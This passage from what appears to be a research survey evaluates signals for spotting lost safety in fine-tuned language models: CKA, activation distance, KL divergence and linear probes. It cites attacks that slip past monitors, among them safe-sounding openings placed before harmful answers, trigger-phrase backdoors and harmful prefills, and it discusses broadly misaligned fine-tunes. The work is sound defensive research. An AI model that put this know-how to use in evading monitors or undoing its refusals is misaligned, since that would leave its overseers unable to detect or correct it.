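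CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard formula then gives high scores even to unrelated random data. For n prompts and p dimensions in both models, they approximate the score as p/(p + n + 1), which is 0.98 for 64 prompts and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary along far fewer directions than random noise, so their scores are inflated less, but researchers can't tell by how much unless they use the corrected formula. The score also depends on the choice of prompts, so *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026) compares only changes in CKA on one fixed set.

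### Three guard models

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims for CKA as a safety monitor. The researchers studied guard models, which are classifiers that screen messages before they reach another model. They used LoRA to fine-tune Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, LlamaGuard-3-8B and WildGuard (7 billion parameters) for three epochs on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, none of which was meant to be harmful.

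They measured the geometry with 80 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and recorded the activation at the last token in four layers from the middle of each model to its end. Only 58 prompts were distinct because some were repeated to fill the set. They calculated CKA on 64 of the 80. Their safety subspace had 32 directions. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages dominated the calculation of these directions, but most of the others describe how prompts of the same kind differ from one another, so "safety" is not an accurate name for the whole set.

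To measure behaviour, they gave each model 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each answer as refusal, compliance or neither. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on subspace drift. The table gives their last-layer results for the original model, the fine-tuned model, and the model fine-tuned with the penalty, in that order.

| Measure | Granite Guardian | WildGuard | LlamaGuard |
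|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 85% → 0% → 75% | 35% → 5% → 20% | 5% → 15% → 25% |
| Complied | 0% → 0% → 5% | 0% → 5% → 0% | 5% → 10% → 10% |
| Neither | 15% → 100% → 20% | 65% → 90% → 80% | 90% → 75% → 65% |
| CKA | 1 → 0.00 → 0.98 | 1 → 0.83 → 0.86 | 1 → 0.83 → 0.83 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.97 → 1.01 → 1.08 | 0.62 → 0.47 → 0.54 |
| Distance between group averages | 12.2 → 0.0 → 11.4 | 11.0 → 7.9 → 8.6 | 12.3 → 10.0 → 11.3 |
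| Subspace drift | 0 → 48.6 → 30.4 | 0 → 17.2 → 17.2 | 0 → 46.0 → 38.0 |
| Share of movement in subspace | 0 → 0.77 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.65 → 0.64 | 0 → 0.51 → 0.44 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 → 0.00 → 0.58 | 1 → 0.30 → 0.31 | 1 → 0.12 → 0.21 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that measures of how activations are arranged, such as CKA and the Fisher score, predict safety better than measures of how far activations have moved. They point out that WildGuard's activations moved least, yet it still lost most of its refusals. They also note that the penalty restored Granite Guardian's refusals and CKA, although its activations remained far from where they began.

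The other figures don't support such a general claim. LlamaGuard and WildGuard both had a CKA of 0.83 after fine-tuning, but LlamaGuard refused more than before and WildGuard refused less. WildGuard's Fisher score rose as its refusals fell. Hossain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had damaged a later stage of WildGuard's decision, but they took these measurements at the last layer, after which the model only converts the activation into token probabilities. The result would be explained at least as well if both groups had shifted past a boundary, as in the invented example.

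Comparing the two fine-tuned versions of each model is a fairer test, because the activations of different models have different scales. With the penalty, all three models refused more. Subspace drift was lower in all three, though only barely in WildGuard, and cosine similarity and the Fisher score were higher in all three. CKA was higher in two models and unchanged in LlamaGuard. The measures of movement therefore did no worse than the measures of arrangement. The comparison somewhat favours subspace drift, because the penalty acted on it directly.

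Granite Guardian accounts for most of the apparent success of CKA. After fine-tuning, none of its 20 answers was a refusal or a harmful reply. Hossain and colleagues describe such output as off-topic and incoherent, and anyone who read a few answers would notice that the model was broken. The CKA values of exactly 0 are also suspicious, because the formula for random data shows that even scrambled activations would give a high CKA with so few prompts. A numerical fault could make a layer return a vector of zeros for every prompt, which would produce every zero in that column. In that case, the 0.77 would describe where the original activations lay, not where training had moved them.

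The version of the paper in a 2026 symposium's proceedings adds a plot of Granite Guardian's activations. Hossain and colleagues give the distance between the two groups in this plot as 20.39 before fine-tuning, 0.04 after it and 2.80 with the penalty. The penalty restored 14% of the original separation by these figures and 93% by those in the table. The plot may use a different projection of the data, but the two percentages support very different conclusions about how well the penalty works.

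The behavioural test is also weak because it used only 20 prompts. LlamaGuard's refusal rate rose from 5% to 15%, but that is only a change from one refusal to three, which could easily be chance. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one. A guard model normally gives a verdict on a message instead of refusing it, which probably explains why the keywords matched so little of what the original LlamaGuard wrote. Hossain and colleagues also tested WildGuard on four public sets of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as the judge. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning and was 3.6% with the penalty. This makes the decline in WildGuard more credible, but WildGuard is also the model whose Fisher score moved in the wrong direction.

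They also claim that CKA and the Fisher score give earlier warning than behaviour does. They did not test this. They compared models only before and after fine-tuning, with no checkpoints in between, so their results can't show whether these measures changed before behaviour did.

### Distance during training

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tracked the distance between a model's activations and those of the aligned reference during training, and it gave no early warning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples for 600 steps, with a penalty on this distance, averaged over all layers. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed at about 35, while the model's rate of harmful answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests rose from 12% to 59%. A model fine-tuned on 500 harmless examples without the penalty moved further from the reference than this one did. A distance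 alarm sensitive enough to catch the harmful run would therefore have gone off in the harmless one too.

Distance between weights was no better as a warning sign. In a similar run with a penalty on the weights, harmful answers rose from 8% to 73% while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

These runs were stress tests. The penalty pushed the optimiser to find harmful changes that cost little distance, and ordinary fine-tuning applies no such pressure. They prove that a model can lose its safety without moving further from the reference, but not that this is common. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) gives an example from unpenalised training in which distance and harm went together. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples that its method ranked as most damaging to safety, the activations of Llama models on harmful prompts shifted markedly. After fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-ranked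 examples, they stayed close to the original. (Activation distance also serves as a baseline for the more elaborate detectors in "Monitors that combine several directions".)

The choice of prompts and layer may matter more than the choice of measure. A general penalty on distance had failed, but Lu and colleagues succeeded by keeping activations close to those of the reference on just eight harmful prompts, at the last layer, which determines the model's next word. Across four tasks, with training data that was 10% harmful, an average of 5.7% of answers were harmful with this defence, against 70.7% without it.

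### Separating safety changes from general ones

One way to discount ordinary learning is to compare how much a layer changes on harmful prompts with how much it changes on harmless ones. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, calculated this ratio with CKA:

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

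They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. Afterward, the smaller model fulfilled 20% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10%, and the larger fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. In the 3-billion model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. In the 7-billion model, it ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and was below 1 in most of the later layers.

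A high ratio is not always meaningful. It reached 2.21 in some early layers of the smaller model, but CKA there had barely changed on either set of prompts, and Zhu and colleagues treat those values as noise. The method can also miss a shift between the two kinds of prompt, as follows from the proof above, because each CKA centres one kind on its own average. If the activations for all the harmful prompts moved together towards those for the harmless ones, as in the last row of the invented table, both CKA values would be 1 and the ratio would be undefined.

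Zhu and colleagues then used the ratio to choose which layers to penalise during training, this time for movement along a direction that separates refusing from complying. Penalising the peak layers was enough to restore safety in the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the activations still moved in later layers, so the researchers had to extend the penalty to layers 19 to 32. A monitor that covered only the peak layers could miss damage in the same way.

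Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and two models from other families, none of which came to fulfil more harmful requests. They report the ratio only for the two models that became less safe, not for these three, so it is unknown whether a ratio above 1 distinguishes unsafe fine-tunes from safe ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether harmful and harmless prompts move closer together as safety declines, as the Fisher score assumes. In *Q-realign* (2026), the separation between them shrank markedly after fine-tuning, and harmful answers rose sharply. *DataShield* (2026) found that the two kinds of prompt remained clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, and traced the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that their models still recognised harmful requests that they went on to fulfil. The training data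 may explain the difference, because the *Q-realign* experiments mixed in varying amounts of harmful text. If so, the Fisher score would be least reliable for harmless fine-tuning, where developers have the least reason to expect a loss of safety.

### Movement back towards the base model

Comparing a model with a second reference model can show where it has moved to as well as how far. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, trained only to predict text; the instruct model, which its developers trained further to be a helpful and safe assistant; and a copy of the instruct model that became broadly misaligned after Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code. These models have 32 billion parameters, several times more than most of the others in this section.

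Giordani ran examples of insecure code through the base and instruct models and took the activations on the first 64 tokens of each answer. At every layer, he subtracted the base model's average activation from the instruct model's to get a direction from one to the other, then measured how far along it the base, instruct and misaligned models lay. The misaligned model stayed close to the instruct model in the early layers, but moved back towards the base model from about layer 30. Giordani concludes that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier alignment, and that the harmful behaviour is a return of earlier behaviour.

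The same pattern appeared when he repeated the measurement with other text, including harmless coding exercises and factual questions. He takes this as a sign that the erosion is general. It could also mean that the model had lost some effects of instruction tuning unrelated to safety, such as its style of answering, since the direction from base to instruct contains all the effects together. Output probabilities don't distinguish between these explanations, because the misaligned model gave the written answers a higher probability than the instruct model did on all nine of his datasets, four harmless and five harmful.

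A control model could separate the two explanations, but Giordani didn't measure one. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user requested for educational purposes, and these did not become broadly misaligned. If such a model moved back towards the base model by the same amount, the movement would have little to do with misalignment.

A single line between two models also conceals movement away from the line. Put the base model at (0, 0) and the instruct model at (10, 0). A fine-tuned model at (4, 30) would appear to have gone most of the way back to the base model, but it would be three times as far from it as the instruct model is. Reporting the distance to both models along with the projection would reveal this. (Which reference to keep when a model goes through several rounds of fine-tuning is a question for "From a signal to a decision".)

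### Reading a change in similarity

A fall in similarity is good evidence that fine-tuning has changed a layer, and detecting it takes very little computation. But it rarely shows what changed, because a new subject, a new style of answer, weaker refusals or a numerical fault could all cause the same fall. It is best used to choose which checkpoints and layers to examine more closely.

To use similarity as a warning sign, a team needs a baseline from a harmless fine-tuning run of the same length on the same model. It should use the same prompts each time and record the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts alongside CKA, which discards these averages. The behavioural test is still needed when similarity is high, because the harmful model in Lu and colleagues' study stayed closer to its reference than the harmless one did.

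## How far output probabilities move on held-out prompts

Activations can move a long way without changing a model's answers, because the movement may not affect what the later layers compute. KL divergence avoids this problem by comparing the models' outputs, the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. It takes little more compute than the activation measures. One pass over a prompt and an existing response gives the checkpoint's next-token probabilities at every position, without generating text or needing a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful.

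Working with probabilities also removes some of the noise in behavioural tests. Suppose the aligned reference refuses a request 99.9% of the time and a checkpoint refuses it 90% of the time. A tester who samples one answer from the checkpoint will see a refusal nine times in ten and miss the change, but comparing the two models' output probabilities shows it on every pass.

### From one token to a whole response

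Let P be the reference's probabilities for the next token and Q the checkpoint's, after the same text. The KL per token is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is 0 when the two models agree completely, and it has no upper limit.

KL divergence depends on the order of the models. If the request above has only two outcomes, refusal and compliance, then KL(P‖Q) is 0.10 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. The second is larger because it weights each outcome by the checkpoint's probability, and the checkpoint complies a hundred times as often as the reference.

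The KL between two models' whole responses is the sum of the KLs at each position, averaged over responses that the first-named model generates. This is because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same identity to convert between KL per token and KL per response, which is the mean KL per token multiplied by the response length. Both are in nats, so a figure of 0.02 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

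If the reference comes first in the KL, it can generate its responses once and a team can reuse them at every checkpoint. If the checkpoint comes first, each checkpoint has to generate its own responses, which saves less compute. Some researchers instead use fixed responses from a third source, such as harmful answers from a jailbroken model. With these, they can test whether a checkpoint would continue a harmful answer that has already begun, which they can't test with the reference's own refusals. But the sum is then no longer the KL between the two models' responses, and the guarantee derived below no longer applies.

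### Why the first tokens count for most

Much of the interest in KL as a safety signal goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. A model that has begun a refusal will usually finish it, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening.

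Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models at each token position of fixed harmful answers. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. When the researchers wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer for the aligned models, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

The same few tokens changed most when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. This time they compared each checkpoint with the aligned model on the checkpoint's own answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22%, 76% and 88% after two, four and six training steps, while the KL divergence grew mainly at the start of the response.

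Averaging the KL divergence over a whole response can hide a large change at the first token. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from nearly 100% to about 2%, the KL at the first token is about 4 nats. If nothing else changes, the mean over a 200-token response is only 0.02 nats per token, which looks negligible.

Measuring only the opening of an answer can miss harmful changes later in it. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes an attack that puts a safe-sounding opening in front of the harmful answers in the training data. The fine-tuned model learned to refuse at first and then answer the request. The attack also defeated a defence that kept the first five tokens close to the reference, so a KL taken over those tokens would probably have stayed low.

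Safety training can also affect tokens well past the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppressed harmful text at tokens 20 to 100. Averaged over three models, the score rose from 3.3 with the standard training procedure to 9.0 with the paper's modified one. In a model with deeper alignment, more of the decay could appear late in the response, so it is safer to record KL separately for the opening and for the whole response.

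### What a low KL guarantees

A low enough KL value limits how much behaviour can have changed, whereas a low value on the activation measures does not. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* proves a version of this limit to support its own training method, but the argument holds for any two models.

Give every response a harm score f between 0 and 1. For one prompt, let P(y) and Q(y) now be the probabilities that the reference and the checkpoint produce the whole response y. The change in average harm is:

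Σ f(y) [Q(y) − P(y)]

The increase in the average of f is largest when f is 1 for every response that has become more likely and 0 for every other response. It then equals the total variation distance between the two models, which ranges from 0 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2). The same limit applies to a fall in harm, and it holds for the KL computed in either direction, because the total variation distance doesn't depend on the order of the models.

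The last step is to average over prompts. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so:

change in mean harm ≤ √(mean KL per response / 2)

The paper's main theorem gives the bound as √(2 × mean KL) instead, which is twice as large. The proof contains the tighter version, and the researchers say they chose the looser one for tidiness.

If the mean KL is 0.02 nats per response, the limit is √0.01, or 0.10. So if the reference complied with 5% of the test requests, the checkpoint can comply with at most 15% of them, which is a guaranteed but loose bound.

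If the mean is 0.02 nats per token and the responses are 200 tokens long, the KL per response is 4 nats and the limit is √2, or about 1.41. The harm score can't change by more than 1, so the limit is uninformative whenever the KL is 2 nats per response or more. To keep the limit at 0.10 for responses of this length, the mean would have to stay below 0.0001 nats per token, and few useful fine-tunes are likely to have a mean that low.

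The limit also applies only to the prompts used to compute the average. A low KL on harmless prompts doesn't guarantee a low KL on harmful ones, and a low KL on plainly worded harmful prompts doesn't guarantee a low KL on jailbreaks. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* describes an extreme case, a model trained to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain phrase and refuse them otherwise. KL on prompts without the phrase could be low however dangerous the model had become.

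A high KL doesn't prove harm. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the answers on the new task, so a high KL there may only mean that training worked. Even on harmful prompts, it may only reflect a change in wording. A checkpoint that replaces "I cannot" with "Sorry" in 98% of its refusals can have the same first-token KL, 4 nats, as one that has stopped refusing.

### A good average with bad prompts in it

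An average over prompts can hide a few severe failures. Suppose a checkpoint no longer refuses 1% of the harmful prompts, the KL is 5 nats on each of those prompts, and the rest are unchanged. The mean KL is 0.05 nats, the same as if every prompt had shifted by 0.05 nats.

The limit still holds, since it allows harm to rise by 0.16 and the true rise is 0.01. But it can't be used to tell a few lost refusals from a small general shift. Taking the square root for each prompt before averaging gives a much tighter limit, 0.016, and requires no further computation because each prompt's KL is already available.

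Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, give a general argument against relying on averages. For each harmful prompt with a safe response, they measure how much log-probability the fine-tuned model has lost on that response compared with the reference model. (Averaged over responses generated by the reference model, this loss equals KL(reference ‖ fine-tuned) per response.) They prove that even when the average loss is limited to μ, a share α of the prompts can each lose more than τ if α × τ < μ. With a limit of 0.05 nats, 1% of the prompts can each lose more than 4 nats.

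Their remedy is to limit the share of prompts with a large loss. In their main experiments, the training method aims to let no more than 5% of the safety examples lose more than 0.1. A monitor can similarly report both the mean KL and the share of harmful prompts whose KL exceeds a threshold. If KL is computed with the reference first, 0.7 nats is a natural threshold, because KL reaches that value when a refusal that used to be certain becomes as likely as not, provided the wording of refusals hasn't changed.

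This doesn't remove the need for a large test set, because a small one may contain none of the damaged prompts.

### KL in models that have lost refusals

The clearest comparison of KL with safety after harmless fine-tuning comes from *DataShield*, where the training data differed only in how risky it was. Its method scores each harmless example by how far the answer pushes the model's activations in the direction of compliance. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 riskiest examples from Alpaca or Dolly, and separately on the 1,000 least risky. These are the attack success rates on HEx-PHI, the collection of harmful requests that Qi and colleagues also used.

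| Model and dataset | Before | After high-risk examples | After low-risk examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 6% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 6% | 91% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 8% | 22% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 8% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 11% | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 11% | 83% | 8% |

They then measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and aligned models on HEx-PHI, token by token. It stayed very low after fine-tuning on low-risk examples and rose sharply after fine-tuning on high-risk ones, mainly at the first tokens. So KL on harmful prompts can distinguish two harmless-looking runs of equal length, which the number of training steps can't do. However, the paper shows only curves for the two extremes, without a correlation, and a monitor is most useful for the cases in between.

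In *SafeCOMM*, a study of models for the telecommunications industry, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of technical questions. They then measured the KL between the fine-tuned models and the unaligned base model on harmful prompts about telecom networks, such as how to destroy a base station. Because the comparison is with the unaligned model, a high KL has the opposite meaning here and indicates that some effect of safety training remains.

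| Training data | Size | KL from the base model | Harmful answers: telecom prompts | Harmful answers: DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | – | – | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| TSpecLLM | 80 | highest | 16.0% | 17.5% |
| TeleQnA | 8,000 | middle | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| TeleData | 600,000 | lowest | 22.0% | 27.0% |

On DirectHarm, a general set of harmful prompts, ranking the models by KL gives the same order as ranking them by safety. But there are only three models, and ranking them by training set size also gives that order. In all three, the KL was high for the first few tokens and then dropped quickly. Djuhera and colleagues treat this pattern as token-level proof that telecom data degrades safety. Qi and colleagues had found the same pattern in aligned models before any fine-tuning, so the pattern alone is not a sign of decay. The differences in KL between the models are better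 evidence.

In *LookAhead Tuning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about KL and safety. They state, in an equation, that the change in a model's safety correlates negatively with the KL of its first few tokens. They infer this from earlier work, including that of Qi and colleagues, and say their own experiment demonstrates it.

In that experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems or conversation summaries. Their method inserts the first words of the answer into the training prompt to reduce how much training changes the way the model begins its answers. With the better of the method's two versions, the model gave safe answers to 98% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after ordinary fine-tuning and 99% before fine-tuning. The method also produced a lower KL than rival methods over the first four tokens of harmful answers, and a similar KL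 over the next four.

This supports the direction of the claim, but the researchers calculated no correlation coefficient, so the equation is an assumption that fits a comparison of a few curves. Another of their results fits it less well. When responses were prefilled with harmful openings, a rival method, in which the model first rewrites the training answers in its own words, produced 57% safe answers, against 55% for the weaker version of their method. That gap could be noise.

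### Tests of KL as a predictor

Few studies test how well KL predicts lost safety. Most papers that compute it during fine-tuning use it as a penalty to keep the model close to the reference (discussed in "From a signal to a decision"). The best tests of KL as a predictor cover forgetting in general, meaning the loss of any earlier ability.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, KL(original ‖ fine-tuned), measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot elsewhere. They first trained a small image network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. A quadratic function of KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether they used supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, or reinforcement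 learning, which rewards correct ones. The size of the weight changes and several other candidate predictors did not track forgetting consistently.

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the test on language models, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. The R² was 0.71, and they attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

The inequality does not guarantee this, because it does not cover prompts outside the new task. The same weights produce the answers on the new task and on other prompts, so a large change in one will often come with a change in the other. But the study tested earlier abilities such as common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and programming, and did not measure refusals. DataShield's high-risk examples show that harmless datasets of the same size can damage refusals by very different amounts.

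In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured the average loss on the other tasks, which included two sets of safety prompts. Because that average combines safety with mathematics and general knowledge, it does not show how well KL tracks safety in particular.

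*TMS* (2026) presents an inequality like the one above as the reason KL is a meaningful predictor of forgetting. This overstates the result, which only sets an upper bound on the change. Two models with the same KL can fall anywhere below that bound, and one of them may even have become safer. Experiments are needed to determine whether KL ranks models correctly.

A related signal, tied more closely to refusals, is the probability of the tokens that safety training makes more likely. To find these tokens, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions and kept the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, among them "I", "cannot" and "Such". Raising the probabilities of these tokens in the base model cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking the tokens raised it to 41.5%. The same changes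 to 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, the average probability of the 50 refusal-related tokens on harmful prompts fell from epoch to epoch, and so did the safety rate. Because this signal covers only those tokens, it should react less than KL to new subject matter or style. The evidence again comes from one kind of harmful run, in which both quantities decline over time, and the paper does not report a correlation between them.

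A proper test would compute the KL on harmful prompts for many fine-tuned models, including ones from harmless runs, and calculate the KL's AUROC or rank correlation with attack success. This would not need much new training, because *DataShield* already compares data-selection methods using dozens of fine-tuned models, with attack success rates on HEx-PHI from 0% to 91%.

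## Whether probes still separate harmful from harmless prompts

KL divergence responds to any change in what a model might write next, so a change of wording can look like a loss of refusals. A linear probe, by contrast, predicts only whether a prompt is harmful. In most experiments, probes could still separate harmful from harmless prompts to some degree, even in models that had almost stopped refusing.

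### Frozen and refitted probes

To train a probe, researchers label a few hundred prompts as harmful or harmless, run the model on each of them, and record the activation x at one layer, usually at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives every prompt a score:

score = w · x + b

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation, and b is a constant. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, so 0 is the usual threshold. An activation has thousands of coordinates, so the classifier has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred prompts, even a random one. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure accuracy on prompts left out of training.

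Only movement along w changes the score. An activation can move any distance at right angles to w without affecting the probe.

A frozen probe keeps the weights, constant and threshold from the aligned reference. Applying it to a later checkpoint tests whether it still separates harmful from harmless prompts. Training new weights on that checkpoint's activations for the same labelled prompts tests whether a refitted probe can separate them, even if the direction that distinguishes them has changed.

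In an invented example, the scores of harmful prompts centre on 2 and those of harmless prompts on −2. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The probe classifies 98% of prompts correctly. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that the harmful prompt scores higher is:

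AUROC = Φ(4/√2) = Φ(2.83) = 0.998

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts centre on −1 and harmless ones on −5. Only 16% of harmful prompts still score above 0, while almost all harmless prompts score below it. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is (0.16 + 1.00)/2 = 0.58. AUROC is still 0.998 because the order of the prompts has not changed. The table shows other changes that fine-tuning could make.

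| Effect of fine-tuning (invented) | Frozen probe: accuracy at old threshold | Frozen probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 3 | 0.58 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Difference between groups turns by 35° | 0.95 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Difference between groups turns by 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| Gap between groups shrinks from 4 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

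The refitted probe detects only the last change, in which the model has lost information. Moving the frozen probe's threshold from 0 to −3 would fully restore its accuracy in the second row but would not help in the fourth. A claim that a probe "survives" fine-tuning could refer to any of the three columns, and none of them measures whether the model still refuses.

### Probes in models that have stopped refusing

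*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tested frozen probes after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers used LoRA to train six open chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Each model refused at least 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench before this training and no more than 6% afterward.

The researchers had already fitted probes on each original model, at four depths between 30% and 75% of the way through the layers. They used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a single dataset, because prompts from different datasets often differ in vocabulary. A classifier that uses only word frequencies separates AdvBench requests from Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe that did equally well on those prompts would be very little evidence about the model. On the matched prompts from the single dataset, the same classifier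 scored 0.834 to 0.846.

Across 72 combinations of six models, four depths and three training runs, the frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 and exceeded the word-frequency classifier's in 67. But the probes' accuracy at the old threshold was at most 0.60 in 49 of the combinations, where guessing gives 0.50.

The scores had shifted, as in the invented example. The researchers measured how far the average score had moved, in standard deviations of the original scores, and this shift had a rank correlation of −0.80 with accuracy. In several combinations, the probe labelled nearly every prompt harmless.

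They then tried to repair the threshold using only harmless prompts, resetting it so that 5% of a sample of them would score above it. This helped in many combinations and made others worse.

A separate check on Llama-3.1-8B is more reliable because it tested the probe on prompts not used to fit it. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for word frequencies, a smaller advantage than the main results suggest. Resetting the threshold raised average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.71. The same reset lowered accuracy on a model fine-tuned on harmless data, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points depending on the layer.

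The average probe score may be a better warning sign than AUROC, since it changed a lot in the same models that stopped refusing. It is a projection on a fixed direction, much like the projection on the refusal direction. But one harmless control on one model is too little evidence that the score stays stable when refusal behavior does.

Refitted probes give an even more stable result. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned three models, two from the Llama family and one Qwen model specialised in code, on 300 harmful examples. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful cybersecurity requests in a HarmBench subset. Probes refitted on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests still had an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, and at every layer the results were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning. The paper notes that this proves only that the information is still linearly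 readable, since a refitted probe can find it even if it has moved.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* includes a control that explains why a refitted probe changes so little. For three of the six models, the paper also tests probes fitted on the base version, which never had safety training. These probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the aligned versions. Most of the ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt therefore comes from pretraining on general text.

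This limits how useful refitted probes are as a warning signal. At any one layer, a refitted probe's AUROC was only 0.026 to 0.043 higher on the aligned model than on its base version. If fine-tuning undid every effect of safety training, the AUROC would probably fall by about that much. With 200 prompts of each kind, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 is about 0.01, so even that drop would be hard to tell from noise.

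### Recognising harm and refusing

A probe can keep working after a model stops refusing because recognising a harmful request and refusing it are partly separate steps. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found signs of the two steps at different tokens. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's message. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were close to those for harmful requests it refused, but at the end of the whole prompt they were close to those for harmless requests it accepted. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

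The subtraction that yields the refusal direction gives a harmfulness direction when applied at the earlier token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so the correct answer for a harmless request resembled a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to make a model produce refusing words without changing its assessment of the request.

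Training models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the harmfulness reading. This makes the reading useful for screening requests. A filter built on it detected 75% of persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. It also makes the reading a poor sign of alignment decay, because it hardly changes even when the model stops refusing.

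The last token of the prompt looks more promising. The probes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* read that token, and their old thresholds failed, which fits the idea that harmful requests had moved towards the accepted ones. However, a summary by Zhao and colleagues reports that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the refusal reading either, which conflicts with that idea.

What a harm probe detects also depends on its layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extracted the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. A harm probe at layer 12 will therefore also pick up some of the refusal signal, while one in the late layers can miss a loss of refusals entirely. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families.

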